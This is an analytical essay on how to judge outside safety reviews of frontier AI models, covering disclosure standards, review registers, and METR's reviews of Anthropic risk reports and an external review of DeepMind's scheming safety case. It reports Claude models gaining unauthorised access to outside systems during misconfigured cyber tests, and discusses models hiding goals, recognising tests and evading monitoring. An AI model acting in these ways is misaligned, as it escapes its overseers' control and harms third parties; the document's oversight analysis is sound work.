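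Publishing reviewers' dissent shows how contested the verdict was. In its preliminary report, the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI noted only that "no member endorses every point". In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wanted the panel to set out the competing views and the basis for each. A small review team could do this in a sentence or two. It could write, for example, "Four of us put the risk at about 1 percent and one at 10 percent, because she doubts that the monitoring would catch a careful model", which is much more useful than an average of 2.8 percent.

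The agreement should also be public, apart from details such as security arrangements. A summary is easier to read, but whoever writes it chooses which clauses to include.

### What current standards leave out

No single document covers all of this. AEF-1 comes closest, and evaluators can attach its completed checklist to a report. SecureBio's principles expand on AEF-1 and apply to every model assessment SecureBio conducts. METR discloses its process separately in each report, so the table combines several of its 2026 publications.

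| Document | Items covered | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | The developer's control over the evaluator; rivals' shareholdings; staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor; a published conflict policy | No specific prompts on recent jobs, past consulting, pending job offers or donors' stakes |
| SecureBio's principles | Funding; other conflicts; dates of access; model versions and settings; whether redactions affect the conclusions; later corrections | Who chose SecureBio; refused requests; changes to the draft; dissent; the agreement |
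| METR's disclosures | Dates, staff time and interviews; payment and free tokens; job talks; main terms; important redactions | In the Frontier Risk Report, less important redactions, the individual edits that followed companies' comments, and any company that withdrew |

Bak-Coleman identified the gaps in AEF-1 in a critique. They are narrower than they look, because evaluators still have a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. But a checklist draws attention to the questions on it, and a busy evaluator could easily answer them all correctly without considering other conflicts.

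SecureBio partly makes up for leaving out refused requests by saying publicly that it asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and by disclosing which versions it received. If a report mentions only the filtered model, a reader can infer that SecureBio probably asked for the others and didn't get them. SecureBio will also say if it thinks its access was inadequate. A list of refusals would still be better, because few readers will compare a report with a separate policy page.

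SecureBio commits to correcting its published reports when it finds errors or changes its mind, and other evaluators should do the same. Reviewers often learn something new about a model after the report comes out, and a developer may keep quoting the old verdict for months.

All three documents are weakest on the dealings between reviewer and developer, such as who contacted the other first and who proposed which edit. A developer would most like to keep these details private, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has little reason to press for their publication.

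### Signals that survive secrecy

A reviewer who can't reveal the evidence can still use standard statements that readers learn to recognise. METR opens its reports with a short redaction summary, and the wording varies. In its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR stated that the report described every redaction important to its conclusions. The assessment METR published the same day opened with a warning about missing evidence, so readers could tell from the opening lines to rely on it less.

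Readers can sometimes learn from what a report leaves out. In January 2015 the discussion site Reddit stated that it had never received a secret national security request for users' data. It left that sentence out of its next annual report, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment. Users inferred that Reddit had received such a request. Similarly, a reviewer of AI safety findings could include the sentence "The developer removed nothing that would change our conclusions" in its reports, and omit it when it was no longer true. But a missing sentence is ambiguous, and a reader who hasn't seen the earlier reports won't notice it.

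Financial auditors have a clearer system, with a few standard grades of opinion. One is a disclaimer, in which the auditor states that it could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. AI reviewers could also issue disclaimers, and Apollo may soon need to. Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo's limited access at OpenAI could prevent it from reaching a definitive result.

Before the work starts, the developer and the reviewer should agree on what they will publish if the review ends early. For example, the statement could read, "The developer ended the review on [date], before we had answered the questions we set out to answer." A second version would say that the reviewer ended it. Neither would reveal any secrets. If the parties wait until they have fallen out, the developer's lawyers will want to negotiate the wording, and the reviewer may settle for a vague statement about changing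 priorities.

None of these signals helps if the public never knew that a review had begun. To address this problem in medicine, leading journals have refused since 2005 to publish clinical trials that researchers did not publicly register before enrolling patients.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with the US drug regulator's own records. The regulator had judged 38 of 74 trials to be positive, and researchers had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded.

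The same could happen with AI reviews. Suppose a developer commissions four separate reviews of a dangerous model, and each has an even chance of missing the danger. The chance that at least one is favourable is about 94 percent (1 − 0.5^4). If the developer can withhold the others, the public will probably see a favourable report. With a register, readers would also see that three other reviews were commissioned but not published.

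An entry could be short. It would name the developer and the reviewer, list the review questions, and give the start date and the report's due date. The developer could use a code name for an unreleased model. Someone other than the developer should keep the register, and entries should be hard to delete.

Public announcements already disclose some details of how a review will be done. OpenAI's announcement in November named its four assessors and listed the four claims that Apollo would assess, and Apollo promised two reports. If only one appears, people will ask about the other. But these announcements are voluntary, and a developer may not announce a review that it expects to go badly.

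The main drawback of registration is that it may deter developers. METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot let companies leave without this being made public, and some might have declined to join if there had been a public register. Allowing undisclosed exits becomes harder to justify as reviews become routine. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and could list the participants before the exercise starts.

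### Two reviews with the same verdict

Two hypothetical reviewers each examine a model that a different developer uses internally. Both conclude that the risk of sabotage is low. Their process statements follow.

| Item | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | The developer, which approached nobody else | The developer |
| Payment | $400,000 from the developer, paid in advance | None |
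| Ties | One of five reviewers left the developer in 2024; she did not work on the parts about training | "Managed under our policy" |
| Dates and hours | 5 January to 27 February; about 1,500 hours | 9 to 11 March; about 50 hours |
| Systems seen | The internal model with and without filters; 5,000 transcripts drawn at random | The internal model with filters; 5,000 transcripts chosen by the developer |
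| Requests refused | 2 of 31, both for training code | Not stated |
| Redactions | 14; they lower confidence in one finding but do not change the verdict | "Some confidential details" |
| Changes to the draft | The developer proposed 22; the reviewers accepted 9, all corrections of fact | "The developer gave feedback" |
| Dissent | One reviewer rated the risk as moderate | Not stated |
| Agreement | Published, without security details | Confidential |

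Review B's reviewers took no money, which is a real advantage. Their statement mentions no refusals or disagreements, but "not stated" may mean either that there were none or that the reviewers could not disclose them.

The bigger differences are in how long each team worked and who chose the transcripts. Review A's team worked about 30 times as long and drew its own sample, so the developer could not have steered it away from the worst cases. Review B's team may have done the best job anyone could in three days, but it had little chance of finding a problem that the developer had missed.

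A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous and neither reviewer ever fails a safe one. From the process statements, a reader guesses that a review like A would catch 80 percent of the dangerous models and one like B would catch 20 percent. Review A would then pass 84 models, 4 of them dangerous, and Review B would pass 96, 16 of them dangerous. A verdict of "low risk" would therefore lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 5 percent if it came from Review A, but only to about 17 percent if it came from Review B.

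The catch rates are guesses, and another reader might put Review B's at 40 percent. The remaining chance of danger would then be 13 percent, still more than twice the chance after Review A. Without the process statements, she would have had no reason to treat the two verdicts differently.

### Where disclosure runs out

Disclosing a conflict does not remove it, and the experiment with the jar of coins suggests that readers may not correct for it enough. Tucker and colleagues write that "transparency reveals influence; structural separation is what limits it". If a developer pays its reviewer and can drop it next year, that pressure remains even when the process statement describes it accurately.

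A good process statement also doesn't replace the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She doubts that anyone can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. This is a serious problem for heavily redacted reviews, because other researchers can't check reasoning they can't see. Knowing that METR's team worked for 11 weeks gives them a reason to take its estimate seriously, but it doesn't help them find mistakes in the reasoning.

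Long checklists can produce answers that are literally correct but incomplete, such as METR's "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. One remedy is to end every form with an open question that a reviewer could still dodge, but only knowingly: "What else would a sceptical reader want to know about how you did this review?"

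Reviewers may also suffer for being candid. A hostile journalist could easily get three headlines from Review A's statement, about the refused requests, the redactions and the dissenter, but none from Review B's. If disclosure stays voluntary, evaluators will notice this and write statements more like Review B's. A common form would help, because leaving "requests refused" blank looks worse when everyone else has filled it in.

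The developer may also have to consent to the disclosure. Apollo can describe its limits because OpenAI agreed, and another developer could refuse, or agree and then argue over what counts as a "condition" of the work. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter urges companies to limit their non-disclosure agreements and to let evaluators be open about their access and terms, but it isn't binding. Evaluators have more leverage if they publish a standing policy, as SecureBio has done. A developer that hires SecureBio knows in advance that the report will disclose the funding, and readers would notice if a report left it out.

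Few people read process statements, and a register is of little use if nobody follows up on missing reports. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked more than 4,200 clinical trials that US law required to post results. Only 41 percent had posted them on time, and 36 percent had not posted them at all.

A process statement can be useful even if few people read it. Bak-Coleman found the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic by following up METR's own disclosures, and then wrote about them publicly. Most people will never open a process statement and will hear about the worst ones from someone like him. People like him can check these statements much more easily if every reviewer answers the same ten questions in the same order.

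## Judging a finished review: METR on Anthropic, and outside experts on Google DeepMind

Someone who reads a finished review can rarely repeat the work, but can check the conditions under which the reviewers did it.

### Six checks

1. Look for jobs, money, shares and family links that connect the reviewers to the developer or its rivals, and see what the reviewers did about each one.
2. Find out who chose the reviewers and who paid them.
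3. List what the reviewers saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and who picked any samples.
4. Compare the date of the review with the date of the decision it was about, and ask whether a bad result could have delayed anything.
5. Look for the developer's written answer, and for changes that the reviewers have confirmed.
6. Find out who could edit, redact or block the text, and whether the reviewers explain how much that mattered.

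How much each answer matters depends on what the reviewers concluded, so adding the answers up into a score doesn't help much. A reviewer can find a flaw in an argument just by reading it, but needs far more access to conclude that a model is safe, because that requires looking everywhere the danger might be. Poor access should therefore lower a reader's trust in a reassuring verdict much more than in a critical one.

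When a reviewer hopes to be invited back, their criticism is also more believable than their praise. The opposite is true of reviewers who build their reputation by finding fault.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are useful for practising this kind of judgement, because METR has published a series of them about one developer. In each, Anthropic chose METR and didn't pay it, apart from free tokens, and the review couldn't block a release. METR could survive without Anthropic's goodwill, since by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. The access and the control over the text changed from one review to the next.

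### October 2025: agreement after ten weeks of questions

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in an appendix. From 20 August, a small METR team had access to the unredacted draft report, the draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests and a Slack channel shared with Anthropic staff. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the model had shown no signs of deliberately underperforming in tests.

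METR then tried to check those answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. This is a good check because a company that had slanted its answers would have trouble getting these employees to slant theirs the same way. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account matched the company's answers fairly well, though a single interview is weak evidence.

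METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist or verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for each model. Anthropic also redacted some technical details from its own report. METR judged those redactions reasonable, and Anthropic added a description of some of the removed material at METR's suggestion.

The most useful exchange concerned the model's chain of thought. Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a worse guide to the model's aims. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had not looked hard enough before METR asked, but nothing suggests that its first answer was dishonest.

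An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues with Anthropic's report. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. METR's main remaining objection was that Anthropic had overstated how well its tests could rule out hidden bad goals, since a model might recognise that it was being tested. METR still agreed that the risk was very low.

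This review had two small weaknesses. A few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts of Anthropic's report, so METR was partly judging a text that its own people had helped to improve. A non-disclosure agreement also let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, although Anthropic made no changes. METR wrote at the time that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

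### March and May 2026: reviewing the draft and the repair

In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of the same report, one of the version it first received and one of Anthropic's revised version. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 4.6, the two versions date from 11 February and 3 March. METR recommends reading the review of the earlier version. This is an improvement on October 2025, when readers got only the final review and a count of the issues no longer present. A developer deserves credit for fixing its report in response to criticism, but readers should also know how good its work was before outsiders reviewed it.

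METR again had the unredacted report and other internal material, and again disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests were. It knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected there was more. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and said it was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

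The harshest verdict, on 8 May, concerned a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought Anthropic had ignored much of the danger, because AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

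METR still agreed with the conclusion, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but it had not shown why at the time it needed to know.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned revisions, but in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it still wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anyone who saw only that Anthropic had "revised the report in response to external review" would have been misled about METR's verdict.

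### September 2026: an incident found while preparing for a reviewer

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that should have been cut off from the internet, but someone had misconfigured the test environment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review by METR.

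Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR, so the review led to an important finding before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

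In its March review, METR was partly reassured by Opus 4.6's clean record in public use. Neither METR nor Anthropic then knew about the fourth incident, which had happened in January. That incident occurred in a test, with an early version of the model and without the usual safeguards, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. But a clean record is weaker evidence when the company has not searched thoroughly for incidents. METR had made nearly the same point in October 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

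In September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for the investigation and promised to publish the terms of METR's access. Readers will be able to compare those terms with a note METR published on 28 July, before it had an agreement to defend. The note covers the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might need.

### October 2026: a sharp review under a full veto

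Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, raised the company's own rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from ai.rud.is, noted the change the next day.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it entirely, but did neither. After Anthropic gave feedback, they made only minor changes and kept all their conclusions.

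Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is much weaker agreement than METR gave in 2025, because the main reason for it will no longer hold as the models improve.

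Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only that report could not have discovered for themselves that it gave too favourable a picture.

Anthropic's unused veto shows why the sixth check has to cover each document separately. The same reviewer can work under quite different terms within two months, so a reader told only that METR reviewed a document could not tell which terms applied. For its 1 September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR wrote a first draft, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR then signed off on the result (METR, 2026). By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR employees company equipment and access to internal tools, and kept only the authority to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes'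 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### November 2026: more access and less to show for it

When METR assessed how fast Anthropic is improving its models, it had much better access than reviewers had in any of the earlier reviews. METR held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on staffing, computing and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

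METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, but the assessment is not evidence of how much computing power Anthropic uses for safety. Readers could easily have missed this if METR had not disclosed the change.

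Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, but readers can still see how uncertain the benchmark part of METR's estimate is. In the main analysis, scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, including other developers' models gave 1.4, and METR's team was not unanimous.

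Much of this did not reach the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was about tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and it is unclear how far those gains carry over to messier work. Readers can better judge how much to believe the finding if they read METR's own wording first.

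METR disputed Anthropic's public statement that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he defended them and did not promise any changes.

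METR came closest to contradicting Anthropic outright in its companion review of the August report's section on automated research, where it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The evaluator who had been in job talks with Anthropic turned down the offer, and a colleague without that conflict checked the evaluator's work.

### Criticism that always ends in agreement

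METR has published several conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, even though it has friends there and wants to be invited back. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of capture, in which the reviewer writes what the developer wants to hear.

A rough calculation shows how good this evidence is. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that METR is captured in this way at 30 percent. A captured reviewer might still publish something like the May review one time in ten, to look independent, while an honest one might do so half the time. The May review should then lower the reader's estimate to about 8 percent (0.03 divided by 0.38).

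Now suppose the reader worries instead that METR believes everything it publishes but leaves out its most damaging points. Such a reviewer would be just as likely as any other to publish the May review, so the chance that METR does this stays at 30 percent. METR has admitted to leaving out some unflattering claims before, and outsiders can't tell from the published reviews how much it left out.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in all five of its reviews of these reports, even when it criticised the reasoning. The obvious explanation is that the risk was low. No catastrophe has happened, and in May METR had evidence of its own. But a reviewer under mild pressure would also tend to criticise the reasoning and accept the verdict, because it is easier to tell a company that its survey was too small than that its model is too dangerous to use. A case in which METR thinks the risk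 is high would be a better test of its independence.

Readers could learn something from other evaluators with similar access and from incidents that come to light later. If one of these reveals a serious problem that METR must have seen but did not mention, the 30 percent should go up. The January incident does not count against METR in this way, because Anthropic itself had not found it.

Another weakness is timing, which has got worse. METR's first review came out on the same day as Anthropic's report. The March review came 29 days after the version it covered, and the May review at least 69 days after the report. The two reviews of the August report took 67 and 83 days. When a new model arrives about every two months, a review that takes nearly three is partly out of date by the time it is published.

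Anthropic's record of responding to reviews is mixed. It corrected its first report substantially and revised the next two. METR recommended in October 2025 that Anthropic measure how well its monitoring works, and the August 2026 report includes a section on this, though Anthropic may have planned it anyway. METR's objection about models that recognise when they are being tested has been harder to resolve. METR raised it in October 2025 and again in March, and Anthropic still listed it as a limitation in its August report.

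### Google DeepMind: reviewers with only a published paper

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a *safety case* for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need a high level of stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

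Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind did not hire them. They were affiliated with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Six people worked on the review about a day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from public documents.

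The main text has no statement about funding or conflicts of interest, which is a gap by the standards METR now follows. The visible ties are intellectual. Robin Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, so he had an interest in showing that it works. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who helped conceive the project, also co-wrote a study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) that scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks. An organisation that grades developers may be more willing to find fault than one that depends on developers to invite it. None of this makes the criticisms wrong, and readers can check most of them against DeepMind's paper.

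### How the team worked and what it found

Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's view. The team then made its own list of ways the model could lead to severe harm and compared it with DeepMind's. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for flaws in every step, and criticised each other's results. Finally, the team wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the safety case was not good enough. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset its makers' natural tendency to look for signs that it was safe.

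Many of the gaps they found are basic. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had only meant it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers wrote their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools and memory it might be given, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The scope matters because a model with access to the code behind Search and Android needs a very different safety case from one that helps a few researchers.

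The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind had inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

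The CrowdStrike example is strong because a single change got past ordinary checks and did enormous damage without anyone hiding anything. But it was an accident, and DeepMind was writing about sabotage. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

Barrett and colleagues thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

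The main objection to their review is that they judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. If the case was only research, much of their criticism is advice for future safety cases. Their method also requires that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Few arguments about advanced AI could pass that test today, and the reviewers themselves attribute the gaps to the state of the field. They also praise DeepMind for being unusually open about its argument and its weak points.

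### Their advice on process

The reviewers recommend starting with what the safety case is for, which decision it supports and how long it stays valid. They say the developer should share its own hazard analysis, but only after the reviewers have done theirs, because people who read the company's list first tend to think of the same dangers. They also want the developer to identify the weakest parts of its argument, after the reviewers have formed their own view.

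They suggest that a developer that has to keep evidence secret should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers if possible. Otherwise, outsiders often can't tell whether evidence is secret or missing.

The reviewers describe openly what did not work. Two of them tried a formal method for weighing the evidence, which sharpened their thinking but produced nothing directly useful. The team also spent part of its four person-months reconstructing information that DeepMind could have supplied. With closer contact, the team could have sent the safety case back early with a list of what was missing. One round of review took three months, and the reviewers leave open whether a faster cycle is possible for companies under pressure to release.

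### How much weight each verdict bears

| Check | METR on Anthropic | Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | Friends at AI companies; one evaluator in job talks in autumn 2026 | One reviewer helped create the method; another's organisation scores developers |
| Choice and payment | Anthropic chose METR; no fee, but free tokens | Nobody at DeepMind hired them; no funding statement in the main text |
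| Access | From one internal report (October 2026) to 11 weeks of data and interviews (November 2026) | Public documents and one clarification |
| Force | Advisory; the models were already in use | None; the review came about ten months after the model's published safety summary |
| Response | Anthropic revised three reports | No recorded change |
| Control of the text | Varied from a full veto to redaction only | DeepMind could comment |
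| Main conclusion | The risk is low, but the case for that is sometimes inadequate | The argument has important gaps |

Readers can give a lot of weight to the DeepMind reviewers' finding that key terms were undefined, because anyone with DeepMind's paper can confirm it. But the review provides almost no evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, because a model can be safe even if its developer has argued badly for its safety.

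METR's reassuring verdicts are harder to weigh. In October 2026 it agreed that the risk was low, but this deserves only modest weight because three people reached that conclusion from one document and had doubts about the methods. Their criticism of the monitoring deserves more weight because it went against the interest of a company that could have blocked it. The November estimate was based on the best access of all, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

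METR's autumn team worked less than twice as many hours as the DeepMind reviewers, and the two teams differed more in what they could see. A developer that wanted a convincing review could give outsiders the access that METR had in November and have them write their own list of dangers before they read the company's.
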